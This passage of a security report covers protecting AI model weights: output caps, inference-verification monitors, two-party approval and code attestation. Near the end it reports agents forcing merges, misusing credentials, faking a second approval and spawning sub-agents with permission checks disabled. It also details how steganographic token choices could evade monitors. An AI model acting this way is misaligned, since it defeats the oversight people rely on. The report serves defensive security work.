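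The exclusion matters most in a rented data center. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains that the design protects against the company that runs the server's software but relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to tamper with it. In the cloud, these are usually the same company. A developer that uses SEV-SNP to protect its weights from a cloud provider therefore still trusts the provider's technicians and security guards.

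DDRop takes minutes to install, after which the attack runs entirely in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that attackers could get access through rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, or legal compulsion. KU Leuven (2025), the university behind much of this work, warned that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The state-backed teams that SL4 is meant to stop could do all of this, and the hardware would cost a tiny fraction of a $10 million budget.

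Confidential computing therefore depends partly on the enclave's guards and its ban on devices. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centers resist interposers better, because someone has to physically install the board. A TEE can help against a remote intruder who has taken over a server's operating system, but it should not count as a defense if the guards fail.

Its record against remote intruders is also mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers an attack that, according to researchers at ETH Zurich, worked every time without physical access. Fabricked gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and could also forge attestations. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (Khandelwal, November 2026) describes two more attacks that let a host read SEV-SNP machines.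 Vendors treat such attacks as theirs to fix, so a developer that installs firmware updates quickly has a better chance against these attacks than against an interposer.

### Where SL4 stops

The enclave in RAND's SL4 list is isolated but not completely disconnected. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose members include security engineers from leading AI companies, has drafted a stricter design for the next level, SL5. The draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

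| | RAND's SL4 enclave | The Task Force's SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside networks** | A few controlled connections with a cap on output | No connections |
| **Links between enclaves** | Allowed within the cap | No direct network links; large transfers travel on encrypted drives |
| **Building** | Guards on every route; no shared rooms | Rules based on those for U.S. classified facilities; interlocking entry doors |
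| **People inside** | Neither one person nor two can enter without further approval | At least two people with the highest clearance; escorts for everyone else |
| **Electronic eavesdropping** | Protection against the simplest attacks | Shielded rooms and racks; filtered power |
| **AI chips** | Confidential computing where available | Chips that keep their memory from the host computer and resist tampering |

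The Task Force places its weight enclaves inside a larger network that is itself air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. Researchers can run experiments in the larger network, but only tested and signed code runs next to the weights. Nothing on the network is open to the public, because the design is mainly meant for a company whose models do AI research internally. A company with an SL4 enclave can still serve customers from it.

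The stricter design might rule out training one model across several sites, because each enclave has to fit in a single facility and transporting drives by vehicle is a poor substitute for a fast network. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and speculate that some training could exchange updates once a day on physical media.

Another option on RAND's SL5 list is to keep the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware that can run the model but cannot release them. Gekker and colleagues call such hardware a secure weight module and expect the complete device to be several years away. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone. AMD has announced tamper-resistant chips, with samples due in the second half of 2027 (TechRadar, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*), but these are for defense and networking and are not data-center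 GPUs.

### Whether a working company can do this

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has tried out isolated working environments as a research project. The May 5, 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says early discussions left the company skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it expected powerful AI might arrive. Anthropic moved the project's first deadline from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on a broad set of ordinary security improvements instead.

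By October 19, Anthropic reported that it had prototyped its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices. It had also looked into which systems would take longest to change so that the company could work without outside connections. Most of the effort went into running real workloads in the prototypes to find out how much the security practices would reduce productivity. Anthropic now plans to run inference (the use of models after training) in isolated environments "in the near future".

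This is progress since May, but it does not show that a company can run an SL4 enclave. Anthropic did not focus on the physical security such an enclave would need, and it gave no date for the isolated inference systems. An air gap also exceeds what SL4 requires, so the doubts from May do not count directly against SL4. Inference is probably the easier case because, unlike research, it does not require anyone to examine or change the model.

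Anthropic added goals for physical security at data centers and for platform security in October, as it prepared to build more data centers of its own. IAPS found that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and that the AI data centers now being built are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. Anthropic has not said in its roadmap how much the prototypes reduce productivity, which other developers would need to know to decide whether to do the same.

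## Narrow, rate-limited interfaces to the weights

An enclave with no connections would protect the weights well, but nobody outside it could use the model. Researchers need to train and study the model, and customers need answers from it. Each interface that serves them could also let an insider, or an intruder using an insider's account, copy the weights. A developer can limit what the interface does, how much data comes out of it, or both.

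### The three interfaces at SL3

RAND describes three kinds of interface for SL3 and lets a security team reject some or add others. Access to every copy of the weights must go through at least one of them.

The first kind lets people use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers get a function that accepts text and returns either tokens or the scores the model gives each possible next token. Trusted researchers who want to train the model further get two more functions. One accepts text in numerical form and returns the output of the model's final layer. The other works backward from the final layer and returns numbers showing how changing the input would affect the result.

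Certifying a function requires checking what repeated calls could extract, as well as whether any single command copies the weights. For example, a script could copy a whole model through a function that returns one weight by its position, even though a single weight is useless. Copying a 1 TB model that stores each weight in two bytes would take about 500 billion calls.

Letting researchers choose the loss function is dangerous because it can reveal the weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Researchers often want to write their own formula for the loss, and common formulas include the weights, for example to discourage very large values. An engineer could write a formula that equals the first weight, then the second, and so on, and read the whole model from the reported losses.

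Even a well-designed function reveals a little about the weights, because every answer depends on them. RAND cites researchers who extracted one component, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. The experts RAND interviewed rated extracting a full model this way anywhere from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". SL4 includes adding small random changes to the outputs to make extraction harder, though RAND considers such AI-specific defenses less reliable than most of the measures it lists.

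The second kind of interface lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights. They upload code and data through one connection and receive results through another, which strictly limits output. The code can read every weight, so protection depends entirely on the output limit.

The third is an isolated room. Staff there can run any code and see unlimited output, but the machines have no network or working USB ports, and nobody may take storage devices in or out. RAND assumes that people can carry very little of a model out in their heads or on paper. The room suits the most flexible research, but it costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

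### Fixed-function hardware and the SL4 cap

SL4 requires special-purpose hardware on every connection between the enclave and the outside. RAND suggests using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, or chips with permanent circuits for interfaces that rarely change. The hardware accepts requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it. An intruder who controls a server inside the enclave cannot open a file transfer or a remote login through this hardware, because it has no circuits for either. A developer that uses FPGAs must also keep the means of reconfiguring them off the network.

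This hardware restricts only the form of the data, not its meaning, so a compromised server could still send pieces of the weights disguised as answers. SL4 therefore also requires a hardware cap on the total output of all continuous connections, such as network links. RAND gives 5 percent of the weights' size per year as an example and says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

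For a 1 TB model, a cap of 5 percent a year allows 50 GB, which is 137 MB a day or about 1.6 KB a second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem from the early 1990s. RAND suggests enforcing the cap with cables of limited bandwidth, but ordinary network cables are far too fast. Even an old 10-megabit Ethernet link could carry 39 TB in a year. A serial line running at 9,600 bits a second would carry about 30 GB, as long as nobody can raise the speed remotely.

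Such a slow connection makes maintenance harder. For example, a 1 GB diagnostic file would take about a week to leave the enclave. The developer could instead cap the total data sent each year, which would let staff send the file quickly, but an intruder could then send the whole year's allowance just as quickly. A steady rate limit gives the security team more time to notice an intruder.

### Setting the cap on effective weight size

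At 5 percent a year, stealing the full 1 TB file would take 20 years, but the effective weight size is smaller. If the model uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit version takes up 250 GB, and a quarter of that version is 62.5 GB. RAND advises developers to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the file's, and preferably less. An intruder who can run code inside the enclave could compress the weights on the developer's own chips.

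If the effective weight size is 100 GB, the 50 GB cap would let a thief take half of a useful model in one year and the rest in the next. An annual limit of 5 percent of the effective size would be 5 GB, or about 160 bytes a second. The table applies the same test to RAND's other examples, assuming that a thief uses the full allowance without interruption.

| RAND's example | Data out per year | Time to take 100 GB | Time to take 1 TB |
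|---|---|---|---|
| **SL3:** 1 percent of a 1 TB file per year | 10 GB | 10 years | 100 years |
| **SL3:** one server limited to 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 29 years | 285 years |
| **SL3:** 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 2 months | 20 months |
| **SL4:** 5 percent of a 1 TB file per year | 50 GB | 2 years | 20 years |
| **SL5:** 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 2 months | 20 months |

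RAND describes the 400 KB hourly limit as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, per second, so RAND may have confused bits with bytes. The discrepancy matters little because the limit is strict either way.

The monthly quotas are a bigger problem. One researcher who used the full quota would take 12 GB a year, which is more than the 1 percent example allows. Fifty accounts could take 60 times the allowed amount. RAND argues that theft through the quotas would take too long to be feasible or useful. That is reasonable for one researcher, but not for an intruder who controls all 50 accounts and needs only 100 GB. To keep 50 accounts within 1 percent of the full file, each could have only about 17 MB a month.

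The SL5 figure is 12 times looser than the SL4 cap for a 1 TB model, although SL5 is the stricter level. The two limits are compatible, because SL5 includes everything in SL4 and its limit also covers drives and documents that people carry out. But the comparison suggests that RAND's numbers are separate examples rather than points on a consistent scale. A developer would do better to estimate the effective weight size, decide how long a theft should take, and calculate the cap from those two.

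RAND states the SL4 cap for a single enclave, but the calculation should cover all enclaves together. If ten enclaves hold the same weights and each may send out 50 GB a year, an intruder with access to all ten could take a different part from each and collect 100 GB in about ten weeks.

Output caps also become harder to use as small models improve. If an effective weight size of 10 GB were enough for dangerous capabilities, a cap of 5 percent a year would allow only 16 bytes a second. RAND warns that output limits may then become impractical.

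### Why serving customers breaks the cap

Suppose a developer's customers receive a million tokens a second in total. If the model chooses each token from about 131,000 possibilities, each token can carry up to 17 bits of information (2¹⁷ is 131,072). The service could then carry 184 GB a day, or 67 TB a year, which is over 1,300 times the SL4 cap for a 1 TB model. A compromised server that used all of this capacity could send out 100 GB in 13 hours.

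The figure of a million tokens is illustrative, but the scale is realistic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic in and out of providers' data centers at "often hundreds of gigabytes per day".

An enclave that follows RAND's 5 percent example can serve customers at only about 750 tokens a second, enough for 25 people receiving 30 tokens a second each. Dividing the service among 1,340 enclaves would bring each one under the cap without making the weights any safer.

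This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. An enclave used for storage or research has little reason to send out much data, so a strict cap would barely disrupt its work. In an enclave that serves the public, a cap low enough to protect the weights would shut down most of the service.

The practical approach is to put the copies of the weights that serve customers in their own enclaves, let tokens leave as fast as customers need, and strictly cap all other output, including diagnostic files. This departs from SL4 as RAND wrote it, which caps all continuous connections, so the developer needs another way to limit what a compromised server can hide in the tokens.

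Rate limits on each account help a little. SL3 already restricts how fast one account can use the model, and RAND says that even a limit of 100 tokens a second would probably make theft take months. At that rate and 17 bits per token, one account would need about 15 years to receive 100 GB. A thousand accounts would need less than six days, so the limit works only if the developer can recognize when many accounts belong to the same thief.

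### Checking the answers against a trusted copy

A compromised server can hide data in its choice of words, a technique called steganography. When two words fit equally well, for example, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. The answers still read naturally, so a filter that looks for strange text or long strings of numbers will miss the theft. An accomplice with a customer account collects the answers and decodes them.

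Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would really have chosen those words. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. Their system works in four steps:

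1. It records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can secretly change.
2. It selects some of the answers at random, so that an attacker cannot predict which ones.
3. A separate server with a trusted copy of the model works out which tokens the seed should have produced.
4. The security team investigates large differences.

Checking an answer takes less server time than generating it. The trusted server already has the whole answer and can check every token in one pass, whereas the original server had to generate one token at a time. For short texts, generation typically uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than checking does.

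Honest servers don't always choose the same token. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. In the experiments, rounding left the next token uncertain at about 2 percent of positions. The checker has to accept either token at those positions, so an attacker can hide data in the choice between them.

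However, the attacker can send at most log₂ k bits at a position where the checker would accept k different tokens. That is zero bits if it would accept only one token and one bit if it would accept two. If the checker would accept two tokens at 2 percent of positions and one everywhere else, the attacker could send an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 when nobody checks. An attacker might be able to send more by choosing prompts that produce more near-ties between tokens.

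Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they estimate that an attacker could steal data undetected at less than 0.5 percent of the original rate. With about 1 TB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. An attacker who needs only 100 GB would finish in about 20 days, so the protection is weaker than the 200-day figure suggests.

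The false-alarm rate is also unclear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. If the rate applies to each token, a service producing a million tokens a second would have up to 10,000 false alarms a second at 1 percent, or 100 at 0.01 percent. Neither is manageable unless the developer combines the results before alerting anyone.

The method also requires that the attacker have no other way to send data out and no control over the checking server or the log. SL4's fixed-function hardware helps with the first condition. Rinberg and colleagues say their system cannot protect the weights on its own, and suggest that developers could also withhold answers that fail the check and regenerate them.

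### Combining evidence from many answers

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses the false alarms. On the four models tested, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one token that differed from the trusted copy's. The paper's monitor therefore looks for differences where the trusted copy scored another token clearly higher, because rounding rarely causes those.

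The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it does not. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "clearly preferred", and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200.

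If q is accurate, honest traffic does not push the score up on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches 200 on honest traffic is at most 1 in 200. Allowing for errors in q raises the upper bound on the total chance of a false alarm to 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. The developer has to estimate q again whenever it changes the serving software or customers start asking different kinds of questions.

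For each model, the researchers simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers. When the attacker did not know which token the seed would select, the monitor caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms.

They also tried the 2025 method with an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. The method classes a token as dangerous only if it is both unlikely under the seed and outside the model's top choices. It missed this attack completely because the attacker used top choices, and it raised an alarm on every honest stream because honest rounding sometimes produced less likely tokens. However, Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine results over time, so this tested one simple way of using their scores.

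An attacker who knows which tokens the seed selects is harder to catch, because the server can limit its changes to places where two tokens are nearly tied. The monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B but missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B over all 250 answers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that such low rates could make stealing weights impractically slow, though not stealing small secrets such as passwords. Stealing weights from a very large service might still be practical. At a million tokens a second, 0.030 bits per token comes to about 120 GB a year, more than the 100 GB a thief might need. A service that size would produce 250 answers in about a second, so a real monitor would have far more evidence, but that would help only if the attack produces suspicious differences more often than q allows.

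### What Anthropic has put into practice

Anthropic has worked on both output limits and verification, and its employee Keri Warr co-wrote both papers. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit data leaving the environments that hold its weights. Its systems can block unusually heavy traffic that suggests theft. Anthropic eventually wants limits so low that even an intruder who controls much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being noticed.

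The controls were part of a security standard aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so they are not evidence that Anthropic meets SL4. In the announcement, Anthropic also did not give the rate or say whether hardware enforces the limits. It did report that building the controls forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

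In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. It also began signing all internal token traffic so that its systems can detect changes to tokens in transit. Signing has revealed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could give enough assurance.

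Running on a live service is an advance over the experiments on small open models, but Anthropic has not said in its roadmap how much data a compromised server could still hide. Checking which weights produced an answer does not rule out theft, because a server could run the right model and still leak data through its choice among plausible words. Signatures don't prevent this if the attacker controls the server before it signs the tokens.

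### Distillation gets past the caps

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Verification cannot stop it, because the answers are what the original model should produce. Output caps don't stop it either, because a useful set of answers can be much smaller than the weights.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. At 17 bits each, 10 billion tokens come to about 21 GB, less than half of the yearly SL4 cap for a 1 TB model.

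A distilled model imitates some of the original's abilities but does not contain its weights, so the loss is smaller than if the weights were stolen. The agencies say that distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. Some of their details need care, because they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, though it only came out in late September 2025.

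Per-account limits are a weak defense here too. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes how these firms spread requests across pools of premium accounts to avoid usage limits. They also use resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide which country the requests come from.

The agencies advise developers to look for signs that accounts are linked, such as use around the clock or new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately. They also want AI companies and cloud providers to compare what they see, because one campaign may use several of them. When a developer suspects distillation, it can show less of the model's reasoning, subtly vary the answers, or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the user. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing why.

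## Who may have access, and approval by more than one person

Output caps and narrow interfaces protect the weights only as long as nobody can quietly remove these controls. Some employees must be able to change the interface code, and a few must be able to copy the weights, for example when a new data center opens. RAND recommends limiting how many people have these powers and requiring more than one person to approve each use.

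### The ceilings and the case for lower ones

SL4 keeps SL3's limits on how many people may have access to the weights. RAND allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a cap on output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Each person needs a concrete reason for access, and permissions expire unless renewed. RAND does not say whether the groups may overlap, so a developer could read the limits as allowing 170 people in total.

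Suppose a state has a 1 percent chance each year of recruiting any given employee or taking over that employee's accounts. If those chances are independent, the risk depends on the size of the group and on how many people the thief needs:

| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

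The 1 percent is illustrative, but the table shows why some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens. RAND replies that tighter interfaces can provide much of the same protection. If 100 researchers share a server with one cap on its total output, a thief who controls all of them gets no more data than a thief who controls one. The argument is weaker where each researcher has a separate quota, because a thief who controls several researchers can combine their quotas. Tighter interfaces also don't address the people who can copy the weights, but RAND's ceiling of 20 for that group is already in the low tens.

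Requiring a second person's approval lowers the risk at every group size in the table, provided that the compromises are independent. An intruder who takes over the system that manages every employee's laptop, for example, may control both approvers.

### How a system refuses a single approver

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the two-party system Anthropic built for its model weights that year. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

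Anthropic does not describe the checks underneath, but a sound system could work like this:

1. The requester's software writes a record of the exact action, the file, the destination, the reason and an expiry time.
2. Each approver reads the record on their own device. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, and signs it with a key held in a chip that cannot export it.
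3. The server that guards the weights checks that the signatures are genuine and match this record. It also checks that they come from different people on the approver list, none of whom made the request.
4. If any check fails, the server does nothing.

The approval checks have to run on the server that controls access to the weights. If they run only on the web page where people click "approve", an intruder can skip the page and send the command directly to the server. A stronger design splits the decryption key among several machines, so that an intruder who controls one of them cannot decrypt the weights.

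RAND insists that nobody be able to bypass the second approval, for example through forced submission, direct file access or software flaws. The table lists three more ways to bypass it that a reviewer should look for.

| Bypass | How it avoids the second person | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Forced submission | The code system lets an administrator push a change through without review | Turn the feature off for sensitive code |
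| Direct file access | Someone edits or copies the file on the server instead of using the approval tool | Remove direct logins; keep the decryption key behind the approval check |
| A flaw in the approval software | An intruder makes the server accept a request that lacks approvals | Keep the software small and test it often |
| Emergency accounts | An account kept for outages skips the usual checks | Split its login between two people; alert the security team at every use |
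| Changes to the rule | One administrator adds an approver or lowers the number required | Require the same approvals for changing the rule |
| Two accounts, one person | Someone approves their own request under another name | Tie each approver to one verified person and one hardware key |

In 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses in its controls. Outsiders can't easily tell how much progress it has made. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report lists two-party approval among ten controls on the weights, but redacts caveats on six of the controls without identifying those six.

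### The 24-hour wait

An intruder who controls several employees' laptops can satisfy a two-person rule alone by proposing a change from one laptop at night and approving it from another. The change might make the interface return pieces of the weights instead of ordinary answers. Hardware keys that require a touch make this harder, but the intruder can wait until the owner touches the key for another purpose.

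SL3 already requires a security review before sensitive actions are executed. SL4 adds a minimum wait for changes to the interface code, so that several people can see a proposed change and block it. RAND suggests a wait of 24 hours.

The waiting period helps only if someone looks at the change before it ends. A change proposed at 6 p.m. on Friday would clear at 6 p.m. on Saturday, when most reviewers are away, so a developer would do better to measure the wait in working days. The developer should also alert security staff on duty, through a channel that doesn't depend on the engineers' laptops, and let any one of those staff stop the change.

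The wait also delays urgent repairs, such as the fix for a flaw that someone is already exploiting. The safest response is to close the interface until the wait is over. This interrupts the service, but if urgent repairs were exempt from the wait, an intruder would try to use that exemption first.

### Copying the weights to a new data center

RAND requires several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the developer monitors and records the process.

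The SL4 output cap complicates the job, because a full copy would take 20 years to leave over the enclave's network connections. The developer could instead move the copy on an encrypted drive, which the cap does not cover, but SL4 bans digital devices in and near the enclave. The approval therefore has to include an exception for that particular drive. In an illustrative case, the copy might go as follows:

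1. **Monday:** One of the 20 people allowed to make copies submits the request. It gives the model's fingerprint, the two enclaves, the drive's serial number, the reason, a limit of one copy, and an expiry time of Friday evening.
2. **Tuesday:** A security reviewer confirms that the new enclave meets the same standard as the old one and that the extra copy fits the approved total.
3. **Wednesday:** A second engineer and the chief information security officer read the request on separate devices and sign it. The server checks both signatures and opens a single copying job.
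4. **Thursday:** Staff bring in the drive, with the further approval that SL4 requires even for two people entering together. The server writes an encrypted copy and closes the job. The decryption key stays behind.
5. **Friday:** The drive arrives. The new enclave proves which hardware and software it is running, and the key service sends the key to that enclave alone.
6. **Completion:** The new enclave checks the fingerprint and records the result. The developer adds the copy to its inventory, cancels the permission, and destroys the drive.

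If someone steals the drive in transit, they get an encrypted file without the key. The request expires if the trip runs past Friday, and the team has to start again. This is inconvenient but safer than leaving an old approval open.

### Bybit: genuine approvals for the wrong action

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people's signatures, and the signatures on the transaction that moved it were genuine.

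Bybit's staff prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by Safe, an outside company. The thieves had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to plant malicious code in the page, written to act only on Bybit's wallet. When the staff prepared a routine transfer, the page displayed the transfer they expected but sent different data to their signing devices. That data contained an instruction to replace the wallet's controlling program with one the thieves had written. The devices did not make the difference obvious, and the staff signed. The thieves then emptied the wallet without needing any more approvals.

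Every check in the four-step approval system above would have passed, because the signers were different people with their own keys and their signatures matched the data. Another signer who relied on the same page would not have helped, and a 24-hour wait would have helped only if someone had used it to inspect the raw instruction.

People approve what they see on a screen, but their signature covers the data underneath. If one computer supplies both, an intruder who controls it can make them differ. An approval system for model weights therefore needs three things:

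- **A display on the signing device.** The device should build its description of the request from the same data it is about to sign. The small keys that most people use for logins have no screen, so a touch proves only that someone was there.
- **Separate devices and software for the approvers.** Otherwise one compromised machine or web page can mislead them all.
- **Requests that a person can read.** "Copy this model to this site once" fits on a small screen. The device should refuse to sign anything it cannot display in full.

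A developer could give each approver a small dedicated computer that only shows and signs requests. With at most 20 people able to make copies, the cost would be trivial.

### Vetting the people

Good displays don't help if an approver is working for the thief. SL3 requires background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Repeating the screening matters because someone can be bribed or extorted after passing the first check.

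SL4 adds a two-tier program. Everyone with access to the internal network or code must follow rules comparable to the U.S. National Insider Threat Policy, which the government requires for handling classified data. People with direct access to the weights are covered by something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the U.S. military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. The SL4 program includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies, which a private company can't arrange on its own.

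There is little evidence that vetting works. RAND cites a U.S. Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out, other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. This finding supports training staff to report concerns, but it covers only people who were caught, and it doesn't show how many honest employees behave the same way.

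SL4 also calls for occasional integrity tests. RAND says it is unclear how well they predict misconduct, although at least some forms deter it. Because spies are rare, even a fairly accurate test would flag mostly honest people. Suppose one of 100 employees is a foreign agent, and a test catches 80 percent of agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people. It would flag about five honest employees, and only about one flag in seven would be correct. A flag may justify a closer look at an employee but not a dismissal.

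Investors are on the SL4 list too, because a major shareholder could press a company to weaken its security. RAND points to U.S. government guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence to help decide whom to check. The same concern applies to executives who can overrule the security team. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Under SL4, the company also tells employees how to report suspected illegitimate access to an outside body, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

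Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its protections. It defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic's two-party system is meant to control these same people, so it is better evidence of protection against one stolen account than against a determined employee. According to ai.rud.is, the August report still excludes them.

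### When the second party is a machine

RAND assumed in its 2024 rules that people write and approve the code. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If an employee asks Claude for a change and then approves it, only one person has looked at the change. Having a second copy of Claude review it doesn't add a person, and both copies may miss the same flaw or follow the same malicious instruction hidden in a file.

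A single approver may not review requests carefully. In February, Anthropic reported that most users of Claude Code, its coding agent, automatically approved code changes and simple commands. Employees usually saw other commands before they ran, but Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It suspected that people had grown careless because almost everything they reviewed was harmless. People who approve access to weights could fall into the same habit if they saw dozens of routine requests a day.

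Anthropic also used an AI supervisor, which ran on at least 10 percent of code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees. In an early test, it caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic attacks. In real use, it raised about 10,000 flags a week, and after further AI filtering a researcher read about 20 transcripts. By August, researchers were reviewing about 50 a week, ai.rud.is reports. This review helps find patterns of bad behavior, but it cannot replace approval because it happens after the action.

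Agents have already tried some of the bypasses in the table. Anthropic found that, in very rare cases, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to force changes into the main branch of a code repository or used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent with internet access proposed a change to a real open-source project, hiding malicious code inside a genuine bug fix. It then faked an approval from a second account it controlled, which a system that counted accounts would have treated as a second party.

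An agent can also end up with more access than anyone meant to give it, as happened in an accident at Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents, so Anthropic learned of the problem from the missing jobs. Anthropic says controls added since would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

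Anthropic's published rules only partly settle what agents may approve. Its February report specifies a second *employee* for access to the weights, which excludes agents. For code, Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude helped review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that automated review now covers changes to infrastructure code before they merge. Neither document says whether an agent's review can replace a person's on the most sensitive code.

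To remain effective when employees use AI agents, a two-person rule would have to count the employee directing an agent as the author of its work and require approval from two other people. Agents could block a change but not approve one, and they would have their own accounts, so that the logs distinguish them from the employees they work for. Approval would require a physical action on a separate device, which an agent running on someone's laptop cannot perform. With this process, people could review the small part of a laboratory's code that controls the interfaces, the output caps and the approval system itself, but they could not review most of the code.

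AI agents also need limits on what they can access without approval. Since April 2026, Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, though it gives no figures. By January 1, 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI".

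## Letting only approved code read the weights

Two-person review protects the weights only if the servers run the code that people reviewed. Otherwise, an intruder who can start their own program on those servers could read the weights without anyone's approval. SL4 therefore allows only audited, signed code to decrypt the weights, and developers can enforce this with two techniques.

Before a program starts, binary authorization checks that a trusted system built it from reviewed source code. In workload attestation, the hardware reports which program is running, and a key service uses the report to decide whether to release the key that decrypts the weights. Binary authorization mainly guards against employees and stolen accounts, while attestation can also guard against someone who controls the server.

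### From source code to decrypted weights

The table follows one program through both techniques.

| Step | What is verified, and by what | What a forged input would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Review** | The code system checks that someone other than the author approved the change | A fake approval puts malicious code into the official source |
| **Build** | An isolated build system compiles that source and records what went into the program | A compromised build adds code that no reviewer saw |
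| **Signature** | Later steps use the build system's public key to check that nobody has altered the program or its record | A stolen signing key makes any program look official |
| **Admission** | The cluster's controller compares the program and its settings with a written policy | A false record or altered policy lets an unapproved program start under a trusted name |
| **Measured start** | Hardware takes a hash of each piece of software as the machine starts | False measurements hide a modified operating system |
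| **Attestation** | The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the hashes with its approved list | A forged report makes the thief's machine look approved |
| **Key release** | The key service encrypts the weights key so that only the attested program can read it | A thief who substitutes their own public key receives the weights key |
| **Decryption in memory** | The program checks that nobody has altered the encrypted file, then decrypts it | A substituted file could change the model's behavior but would not reveal the real weights |

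Forgeries at the start of this chain are the hardest to catch, because each later step relies on the earlier ones. If an intruder gets malicious code through review, the build system will sign it, the controller will admit it, and the hardware will correctly report that the approved program is running.

### How Google checks a program before it starts

Google runs its services on Borg, a system that assigns programs to large clusters of servers. Google (2019) published its design for binary authorization on Borg, which is meant to defend against insiders and against outsiders who use an employee's stolen login. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the system as of May 2024.

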